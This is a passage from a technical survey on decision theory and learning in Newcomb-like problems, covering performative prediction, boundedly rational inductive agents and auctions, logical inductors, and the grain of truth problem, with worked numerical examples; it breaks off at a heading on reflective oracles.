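The average regret per round then shrinks like $T^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of probabilities the agent has to set. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds with one probability, 10,000 with two and a trillion with ten. An agent with two actions in each of ten states has ten probabilities to set, and trying eleven values for each would make about 26 billion policies.

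A learner can avoid the grid by comparing two similar policies and moving towards the better one. At p = 0.5 in the running example, trials of 0.45 and 0.55 would show a difference of 0.5 in favour of the higher value. But this search can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the coordination game described earlier, a policy that plays action a with probability x earns $3x^2-2x+1$, which falls until x = 1/3 and then rises. A learner that starts at x = 0.3 will move to x = 0 and earn 1, although x = 1 earns 2. A grid of eleven policies would find x = 1.

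### Repeating what has worked

Oesterheld shows that an agent makes the choices EDT recommends if it repeats choices that preceded high rewards, a rule called the law of effect. An agent can follow this rule even though nobody can observe what reward a different choice would have brought. This motivates the result, because if such counterfactuals can't be tested, decision theories might seem untestable too.

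The result holds only if each option's average past reward approaches its expected reward conditional on the agent taking it. This requires the agent to have taken every option many times. The link between option and reward must also be the same in the next decision as in the past decisions being averaged, so the agent must pick out past decisions that are similar in the relevant respect. For example, if the predictor reads the policy, and the agent one-boxed with probability 0.9 for 1,000 rounds and then with probability 0.1 for another 1,000, the link differs between the two sets of rounds.

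| | One-boxing averaged | Two-boxing averaged |
|---|---|---|
| While p was 0.9 | 9 | 14 |
| While p was 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Over all 2,000 rounds | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing did better by 5 in each half but worse overall, because most of the one-boxing happened when the box was usually full. An agent that counts all 2,000 rounds as similar will one-box, while one that counts only rounds with its current policy will two-box. Similarly, in EDT, one-boxing is evidence of a full box only for an agent that doesn't know its current policy. If the agent applies the law of effect to policies instead of actions, the ambiguity about which rounds are similar disappears, and p = 1 has the best record.

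Selection among agents can have the same effect without any individual learning. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match predictors from one population with players from another, whose choices they predict. Each predictor observes which of two types the player is. Backtrackers account for their own predictability when calculating expected utility, and they one-box. The other type ignores it and two-boxes.

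With the payoffs of the running example, a backtracker earns 10 and a two-boxer earns 5. If each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings, the ratio of backtrackers to two-boxers doubles every generation, so backtrackers grow from 1 per cent of the population to more than 99 per cent in 14 generations. If the predictors sometimes misidentify types, backtrackers spread when the predictors' accuracy is above 75 per cent, the same threshold above which EDT recommends one-boxing. Evolution here selects a way of deciding, and the predictors respond to how an agent decides, so each type's success depends partly on that response. Whether this counts in favour of EDT as a theory of rational choice is a separate question.

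### Performative prediction

Predictions in machine learning can also influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative.

A model has parameters θ, and deploying it leads to data z with a distribution D(θ). The developer wants a low loss, ℓ(z; θ). Let

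$$L(\theta',\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

be the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ brings about. Perdomo and colleagues then define two kinds of solution:

$$\text{stable: }\;\theta_S\in\arg\min_{\theta'}L(\theta',\theta_S),\qquad \text{optimal: }\;\theta_O\in\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta,\theta).$$

Retraining a performatively stable model on the data it has produced gives the same model. Mandal and colleagues later applied both notions to policies, as described earlier.

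In their example, a model predicts the outcome of a biased coin from a feature X, which is equally likely here to be 1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX, while the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. For squared loss, the two solutions are

$$\theta_S=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_O=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

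With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable value is 0.25 and the optimal one is about 0.33. When X is 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, which is the true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.83, although the true probability is only 0.77. It still has a slightly lower loss, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, where a developer lowers the loss by capturing the existing pattern better, from steering, where the developer lowers it by moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

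### Stability and ratifiability

In the running example, the model is the policy and the data are the contents of the opaque box. When the predictor has read policy p, a policy p′ earns

$$V(p',p)=10p+5(1-p').$$

A stable policy p maximises V(p′, p) over p′. Since V is linear in p′, a policy is stable exactly when it uses only actions that are best given the prediction, which is the definition of a ratifiable policy. In this problem, the only such policy is to always two-box.

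The optimal policy instead maximises V(p, p). Researchers in this field call the shortfall from it, here 5 − 5p, performative regret.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε limits how far the distribution of the data moves when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards in the parameters by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is 0.5, seven rounds of retraining reduce the distance by a factor of at least 100, while at 0.99 the same reduction can take 459 rounds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice retraining stops when the updates become small enough. Small updates indicate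 that the model is nearly stable, but it may still be far from optimal.

One small problem shows how much can depend on the strength of the response. It belongs to a family that Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, use in their proofs. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, and the data point is z = cθ. Both γ and β are 1, so the theorem requires c to lie between −1 and 1. Retraining replaces θ by cθ, as long as this stays within the limits, and the loss after the response is

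$$\left(\tfrac12-c\right)\theta^2.$$

- At c = 0.3, retraining converges to 0, which is also the optimal model.
- At c = 0.8, retraining still converges to 0, but the loss is now −0.3θ², so 0 is the worst model and the optimal ones are 1 and −1.
- At c = −1.2, retraining moves away from 0 and ends up alternating between 1 and −1.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst available, with a loss that exceeds the lowest possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In the paper's example, this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining is guaranteed to converge. A learner can therefore converge to the worst policy outside Newcomb's problem too.

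Stable models are close to optimal ones when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most $L_z$ when the data change by one unit, a stable model and an optimal one are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. At c = 0.8 in the small problem, this bound is 1.6 and the actual distance is 1.

### Strong responses

When ρ is above 1, finding a stable model can be very hard even if one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem becomes PPAD-complete, as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, once ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the permitted error. They describe stable models as corresponding to Nash equilibria and optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria, because a developer seeking an optimal model commits to one and anticipates the response. Optimal models are no easier to find in general. They show that even a locally optimal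 model can be hard to compute in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision.

A developer who randomises over several models can avoid the difficulty with stability. As described earlier, the successive models of any no-regret learner form a stable mixture, but the number of deployments grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Deployments can be the bottleneck, because a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day yet change its model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to about

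$$d\log(1/\delta)$$

for a model with d parameters and a permitted error of δ, provided that the loss is convex. They need no assumption about how people respond. With ten parameters and an error of 0.01, this is about 46 deployments, compared with about 10,000 for a learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$, leaving out constants and smaller factors. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the permitted error is small. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is well behaved, the average of the parameters in their mixture is itself a stable model.

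These methods reach stability faster, but that doesn't help an agent in Newcomb's problem. To find an optimal policy, a learner has to discover how the environment responds to policies it hasn't yet tried.

### Using the data to try fewer policies

A bandit learner that treats each model as an option records only its loss. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner point out that a developer sees more than this. After deploying θ, the developer has a sample of the data and can calculate how any other model θ′ would have done on it. Only the further change in the data remains unknown, and if the response is smooth, this change is limited:

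$$\big|L(\theta',\theta')-L(\theta',\theta)\big|\le L_z\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

In the running example, the learner can find the best policy in two trials instead of eleven. Suppose it knows that the probability of a full box changes by at most as much as p does. It first tries p = 0 and finds the box always empty. Under any other policy p, the box is therefore full with probability at most p, so the policy earns at most 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p. The learner next tries p = 1 and earns 10. None of the nine remaining policies can earn that much, so the learner doesn't need to try them.

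A learner that uses only the rewards has less information. It can assume only that the reward changes by at most 15 times the change in p, since the opaque box can contribute up to 10 times that change and the transparent box up to 5 times. From the same two trials, it can rule out policies for which 5 + 15p is below 10, namely 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which leaves six policies to try.

The full algorithm has to allow for sampling error, so it works in phases. In each phase, it spreads trial models over the region that is still in contention and collects enough data to reach a set precision. It then discards every model whose lowest possible loss is above a loss that some other model is sure to achieve, and the next phase uses a finer spacing. Its performative regret is of order

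$$\sqrt T+T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}(L_z\varepsilon)^{d/(d+2)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is at most the number of parameters, and it can be much smaller if few models are close to optimal. If predictions have no influence, ε is 0 and only the first term remains. For a traffic app, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner suggest thinking of ε as proportional to the number of users. With many users and many parameters, the number of trials can still grow exponentially with d.

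Knowing the form of the response helps more. If deploying θ shifts the average of the data by an unknown linear function of θ, the learner can use all its trials to estimate that function. The regret then grows as $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in the number of parameters, however irregular the loss is. But these methods depend on the learner's assumptions about the response. The predictor who is paid for accuracy switches abruptly at p = 1/2, so no finite ε describes its response, and a learner that assumed a smooth response could discard the best policies without trying them.

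### When the world also changes by itself

The best policy may also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. In Lee and Zrnic (2026), *Partially Performative Prediction*, a share α of the data comes from a distribution that drifts over time regardless of the model, and the rest responds to the model as before. The stable and optimal models then change over time, so Lee and Zrnic compare the learner with each round's models. Stability regret is the learner's extra loss compared with the stable model, and optimality regret is its extra loss compared with the optimal one.

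In the running example without drift, optimality regret is again 5 − 5p per round. Stability regret is −5p, because the stable policy earns 5 and the learner earns 5 + 5p. It equals external regret in size but has the opposite sign, because it compares what the two policies earn after the predictor has responded to each.

Lee and Zrnic prove that the stability regret of retraining is at most a constant multiple of 1 plus the total distance the stable model moves. If at least a share α of the data is unresponsive in every round, retraining still converges when the response is up to 1/(1 − α) times as strong. For optimality regret, they use a method that deploys slightly altered models to estimate how the loss changes once people respond. Its regret grows like $d\sqrt T\,(1 + D)$, where $D$ is the distance the optimal model moves, so it does not grow exponentially with the number of parameters.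 This guarantee requires the loss after the response to be convex in every round. The loss can stop being convex when the response is strong, as in the small problem above when c is greater than 1/2.

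## Deterministic agents and problems that refer to their own choice

A learner facing an adversary can guarantee low external regret only if it randomises and the adversary cannot predict the random draw. A deterministic program does not randomise, so anyone with its source code can run it and see what it will do, as Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. Oesterheld and colleagues developed a theory of rational learning that deterministic programs can satisfy. In place of low regret, it requires an agent to test advice that predicts high rewards and to follow that advice if the rewards are as high as predicted.

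### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky one. The risky option gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, picks the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the program is deterministic, always picks the option that is worth more, and knows every logical truth, including what it will pick. If it knows that it will pick the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, so it picks the risky one. If it knows that it will pick the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it picks the safe one. Either choice contradicts what the program knew, so no such program can exist. *Death in Damascus* leads to the same contradiction, but there a man who never randomises dies whatever he does. In this problem, an agent that knows less can take the safe option every time and get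 1/2 per round.

That agent nevertheless has high external regret. Suppose a deterministic agent takes the safe option in a share s of the rounds. It earns s/2 per round, because the risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. With the environment's behaviour held fixed, always taking the safe option would have earned 1/2 and always taking the risky one would have earned s. The regret per round is therefore

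$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\,s\right)-\tfrac s2\;\ge\;\tfrac14.$$

| Share of safe choices | Reward per round | External regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No deterministic agent can have vanishing regret in this problem. The deterministic agent with the least regret takes each option half the time and earns half the reward it could.

The problem simplifies one that Oesterheld and Conitzer devised as an argument against CDT. A seller offers two boxes for 1 dollar each, and the buyer may take at most one. The day before, she put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. At least one box always contains the money, so a CDT buyer must think that one of them has at least a 50 per cent chance of containing it. The buyer therefore expects to gain at least 0.50 dollars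 by buying that box. But whichever box the buyer takes contains the money only 25 per cent of the time, so the buyer loses 0.25 dollars on average. An EDT buyer expects this loss and buys neither box.

### Estimates, promises and tests

In the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents, an agent in each round picks one of the available options and gives an estimate $e_t$, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will get. It then sees its actual reward $r_t$. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given, so external regret is undefined.

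The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a given time limit. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions.

The condition called no overestimation requires that the agent's estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

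This condition is easy to meet, since an agent could estimate 0 in every round and choose anything at all. Coverage rules that out. The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option and counts the result for or against the hypothesis. Over a set M of tests, the hypothesis has the record

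$$\sum_{t\in M}(r_t-h_t).$$

The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which it does so. The agent may therefore keep turning down a higher promise only if its tests keep showing that the promise is false.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. This promise always holds, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2. Since the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn at least 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking the safe option in nearly every round.

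The theory uses promises because a learner that only compares average rewards can be misled by which rounds it tests each rule in. Suppose the options pay 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One rule always takes the higher number. Another takes the lowest number above 1/2, or the higher number if neither is above 1/2. If the agent tests the better rule only in odd rounds and the worse rule only in even rounds, they average 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. With promises, the better rule can promise 0.9 in even rounds and outbid the other. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that every deterministic schedule of tests is biased in some environment. Random tests would remove the bias, but they want a theory that works without randomisation.

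### The auction

An auction among the hypotheses produces an agent that meets both conditions. Each hypothesis starts with no money. Round n then goes as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the bid as its estimate.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the agent's reward.
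4. The hypothesis in position i on the list receives an allowance, for example $1/(n\,i^2)$, and so does every other hypothesis according to its position.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, suppose there are only two hypotheses. The one in position 1 recommends the safe option and promises 1/2, and the one in position 2 recommends the risky option and promises 1.

| Round | Bid for safe | Bid for risky | Agent takes | Reward | Wealth behind risky afterwards |
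|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Safe (tie) | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | Safe | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Safe | 0.5 | 0.458 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | Safe | 0.5 | 0.521 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | Risky | 0 | 0.050 |
| 6–33 | 0.5 | 0.050 rising to 0.494 | Safe | 0.5 each | 0.501 |
| 34 | 0.5 | 0.501 | Risky | 0 | 0.007 |

After round 5, the hypothesis behind the risky option has lost nearly everything and cannot win again until its allowance has built up. It next wins in rounds 34, 249 and 1,837, so each wait is about seven times as long as the one before. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent takes the risky option four times and earns 4,998 out of a possible 5,000.

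The proof that the auction works mostly consists of tracking the money. Money enters only as allowances and rewards and leaves only as bids, which are the agent's estimates. No hypothesis has negative wealth, so the total of the estimates can exceed the total of the rewards by at most the total allowance. With the allowance above and any number of hypotheses, the total allowance is about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round. It grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the average overestimate is at most zero in the limit.

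Coverage follows from the same accounts. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis has too little money to bid the full amount it promises, which is at most 1. The hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so if the agent keeps rejecting it, it must have lost nearly all of that allowance by promising more than it delivered.

### How much computation the agent needs

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if every hypothesis runs in time of order g(t) in round t, the agent needs only that time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. At any given time, the allowance can be zero for all but the first few hypotheses, and the agent can ignore those with no allowance until they receive money.

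The agent cannot, however, be as fast as all the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise some hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option that the agent will not take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis every time the agent's estimate was below 1, but would never test it. The proof assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 infinitely often.

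### Guaranteed payoffs and one-boxing

The argument for the safe option also works for any other option with a guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in each round $t$ an option pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate $L_t$. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as protection against schemes to extract money, since an agent that can always decline without a loss will not lose money on average in the long run.

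The same theorem leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent's program. One-boxing then gives 10 whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent must average at least 10 in the long run. Two-boxing gives only 5 whenever the agent chooses it, so the share of one-boxing must approach 1. Each time the agent tests a hypothesis that promises 15 for two-boxing, it receives only 5. (Dividing all the payoffs by 15 puts them on the theory's scale from 0 to 1.)

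The predictor must foresee the tests as well as the usual choices. If it fills the box when the agent tests two-boxing, the agent receives 15, which meets the hypothesis's promise. If this happens in every test, the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis and will start to two-box more often. The auction avoids this problem when the predictor runs the whole program, because the program determines when each test takes place.

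### Payoffs that are too hard to compute

An agent may also face a payoff that is fixed by mathematics but too hard to calculate. Suppose one option pays 0.6 and the other pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, but under standard Bayesian decision theory the agent should work out the digit before choosing, which it cannot do.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agents learn to make such choices. They call a sequence of payoffs random relative to a limit on computation if no method within that limit can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds whose average payoff differs from the expected payoff. If an agent within the limit has an option with such payoffs in every round, it will earn at least that option's expected payoff on average. An analogous theorem covers truly random payoffs.

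For example, suppose the agent chooses in each round between a new, very remote digit of π and a number x drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If nobody can predict the digits better than chance within the limit, the agent learns to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and to take x otherwise. It then averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 for always taking either one. The same reasoning applies to predictors that sometimes make mistakes. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are unpredictable, one-boxing still pays more on average, so the agent learns to one-box.

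### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

When two of these agents play a game against each other, each must receive in the long run at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can guarantee 5 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Results that allow such a wide range of outcomes are usually called folk theorems. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, so the agents can learn to cooperate in nearly every round, whereas no-regret learners always end up defecting.

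The proof constructs the agents. Suppose both players estimate 7 in every round and cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds, chosen at random. They use the other rounds to test each player's two actions. In each test, one player takes the action being tested and the opponent defects, so the player gets at most 5. This tests every hypothesis that recommends the action and promises more than 7, and the payoff falls short of each promise by more than 2. Both players still average at least 9 across all rounds, so neither overestimates. Every hypothesis that promises more than 7 fails its tests, including one that promises 15 for defecting against a cooperator.

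Unlike patient players in a repeated game, these agents cooperate while considering only their current reward. But the construction relies on opponents who defect exactly when a player is testing higher promises, and the theorem equally allows the agents to defect nearly all the time. It establishes which outcomes are possible without determining which of them two given agents will reach.

Oesterheld discussed this gap on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023). Two exact copies will learn to cooperate, because each gets 10 whenever it cooperates and 5 whenever it defects. If the agents are less alike, one may have a hypothesis whose choices depend on something the other agent doesn't react to, such as a pixel in a camera image. That hypothesis can then defect while the other agent cooperates, and cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, though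 their hypotheses were simple and did not try to coordinate with the other agent's. Oesterheld did not know whether cooperation could arise naturally, without making the two auctions almost identical.

### Limits without rates

The theorems describe long-run behaviour, which can take a very long time to appear. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis in position 10 needs more than 0.5 in wealth to outbid the one that recommends the safe option. With an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$, it is first tested after about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds.

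A larger allowance shortens the wait but funds more bad advice. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$, the hypothesis in position 10 can win after about 660 rounds, but the total allowance over 10,000 rounds rises from about 16 to about 327, and the limit on the average overestimate rises from 0.0016 to 0.033. Oesterheld told Filan that one can work out a particular agent's speed from how soon it gives money to a good hypothesis and how much it spends on testing others.

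The agent also never stops testing options that have done badly, because a good hypothesis may have been unlucky. It may take the best option in nearly every round, but if one of the others is disastrous, it will occasionally choose that one too. An agent usually has to follow advice to find out how good it is, whereas someone who only makes predictions can check a new forecaster's record without acting on the forecasts.

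### Considering only the current round

These agents try to maximise only the current reward, so they two-box against a predictor that expects them to repeat their last action. Let s be the long-run share of rounds in which the agent one-boxes. The opaque box is then full in the same share of rounds, and two-boxing is sure to pay 15 when it is full and 5 when it is empty. If hypotheses can use the record of past actions, the theorem on guaranteed payoffs requires

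$$5+5s\;\ge\;5+10s,$$

where the left side is what the agent earns and the right side is the average guarantee. This holds only if s is 0.

One remedy is to treat a series of actions as a single decision and have the hypotheses recommend complete plans. For tasks that never restart, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could promise the discounted total of future rewards, with the agent paying the winner as those rewards arrive. Oesterheld had not worked this out in detail. The main difficulty is that a hypothesis with a good long plan isn't guaranteed to win the later auctions, so it has to bid less.

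Another kind of auction divides the credit between rounds. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a market in which each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, collects the reward for its own action and then receives the next winner's bid. The paper cites the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents as related work, although markets of this kind are older. When the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, a bidder that one-boxes gives up 5 now but leaves a full box for the next round. The right to act in that round is then worth 10 more, so one-boxing is profitable if the next bidder pays close to the full value of that right.

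*Economy of Minds* (2026) proves a guarantee for auctions in tasks with a fixed number of steps. If every bid is within β of the true value of letting that bidder act, each winner is within 2β of the best choice. With bids accurate to 0.01, the total loss over ten undiscounted steps is therefore at most 0.2. The theorem assumes that bids are accurate, whereas in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, limits on wealth make overbidding unsustainable.

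### Should a rational agent have to randomise?

Randomisation makes low regret possible in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Suppose the agent takes the safe option with probability q, and the environment runs the agent's program with a separate source of randomness. The risky option then pays q on average, and the agent earns

$$\frac q2+(1-q)\,q.$$

At q = 1/2 both options are worth 1/2 and the regret is zero. With a small learning rate, Hedge settles there, because the risky option does better when q is above 1/2 and worse when it is below.

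Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise unpredictably in practice, but they object to requiring it. They argue that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent will face, and that it would be odd if a theory of learning worked only because unpredictable randomness happens to be easy to obtain.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add that an opponent who cannot predict the result of randomising may still respond to the decision to randomise. In one version of their offer, the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. In another, she empties them if she sees the buyer tossing one. People who try to be unpredictable without a coin often fail, too. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61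 per cent more often than it lost.

Low regret doesn't lead to the best use of randomness. For a designer whose machine has a good source of it, this is a stronger objection than the wish for a more general theory, which will not persuade them. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent with zero regret earns 1/2, no more than it would get by always taking the safe option. It would earn 9/16 by taking the safe option with probability 3/4, but its regret would be 3/16 per round. If the available options include this lottery, a boundedly rational inductive agent will learn to earn at least 9/16, by the theorem on random payoffs. In the earlier examples, too, agents lower their rewards by lowering their regret.

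But dropping the requirement can leave an agent worse off in games of pure conflict. When Death also learns, and each side gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the man can use Hedge to secure an average of about 1/2 against any opponent that cannot foresee his draws. His maximin payoff from a fixed city is 0, so the folk theorem allows two boundedly rational inductive agents to settle into a pattern in which he wins only 1 per cent of the time. An agent that can hide its draws from an opponent has good reason to do so, even if a general theory of rationality should not demand it.

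### Why logical inductors do not settle the choice

The theory draws heavily on an earlier theory about beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain it by analogy with a stock market. A share in a statement is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the inductor's probability for that statement. Very roughly, an algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

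An agent can use these probabilities to work out the expected reward of each option and take the best one. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that this method can fail even when the agent simply chooses between 5 dollars and 10 dollars. The agent compares its expected rewards conditional on taking each amount. Suppose a trader with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the 10 would bring nothing. The prices then make the 10 look worthless, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets were conditional on the agent taking the 10, so they are called off and the trader loses no money. The same thing can happen in every later round.

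Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar failure in an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. It takes the 10 unless it finds a proof that the 5 would pay more. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. P would then be true, because its first part would be correct and its second part would be an "if" statement about something that doesn't happen, which logic counts as true. The agent can prove that a proof of P would make P true, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the 5.

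In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, no hypothesis can keep the agent from taking an option by making an untested claim about it, because a hypothesis gains influence only by promising a reward for the option it recommends. If a hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises its true value, the reward always matches the promise, so the agent must eventually take the 10 in nearly every round.

An agent that uses a logical inductor can instead force itself to explore. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any option that it expects to take with probability less than ε. The trader's bets on the 10 then sometimes count, and the agent learns to take the 10 in all but a share ε of the rounds. But if the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, the experiments are misleading in Newcomb-like problems. Garrabrant gives an example in which the agent's reward, leaving out a constant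 factor, is

$$\text{the amount taken}+100\times\Pr(\text{the agent takes the 5}),$$

where the probability is the inductor's own. Always taking the 5 would earn 105. But whenever the agent explores, this probability is the same whichever amount it takes, so the 10 always looks better by 5. The agent learns to take the 10 almost every time and earns little more than 10. Similarly, an agent of this kind learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

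A second obstacle remains even if the predictor foresees the exploration. Suppose the agent sees a random bit before it chooses between the 5 and the 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets 100 times the probability that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The best plan is to take the 5 after a 0 and the 10 after a 1, which earns 57.5 on average. But after seeing a 0, the agent gains nothing by taking the 5, and after seeing a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done after a 0. Garrabrant shows that the agent learns to take the 10 in both cases and earns about 10. A Bayesian agent could choose a plan using its beliefs from before it saw the bit, but logical inductors have no fixed prior to use in this way.

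Sam Eisenstat replied in a comment on the post that the simple choice between 5 and 10 has a solution if the inductor satisfies basic logical consistency and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. That works when the agent can prove what reward each option gives, but learning is most useful when the agent cannot prove this. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build boundedly rational inductive agents from logical inductors by adding random or pseudo-random choices. They leave open whether their criterion can be strengthened to make an agent's estimates as consistent with one another as a logical inductor's probabilities.

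## Learning when the agent cannot fully model its environment

A Bayesian learner starts with a class of hypotheses about its environment and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities from its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The usual guarantees for this learner assume that one of the hypotheses is the true environment, a condition called realizability. This condition is hard to meet when the environment contains a predictor that models the learner, because a complete hypothesis about the environment would have to include the predictor's model of the learner. Researchers have looked for classes large enough to contain such a hypothesis, and for ways to learn from hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

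### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow. A policy here covers the whole game and may depend on its history.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some round t (possibly infinite), or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who expects the other to defect from round 50 does best to defect from round 49, which gains 5 in that round and loses nothing later. Whatever the prior over these policies,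 the best response is another policy of the same form. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, the best response no longer belongs to the class and the theorem doesn't apply.

Leike and colleagues consider it typical that an agent cannot fully model its environment, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to priors over that class.

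Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that rational players sometimes cannot learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If small random amounts drawn from a continuous range change the payoffs, and each player knows only their own payoffs, then a player is almost never indifferent between the two sides. A player who responds optimally to a forecast therefore nearly always picks one side rather than randomising. An opponent who could forecast that side would win every time, but a player who foresaw this would switch. Whatever learning rules the players use, their forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive share of the rounds.

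### Reflective oracles

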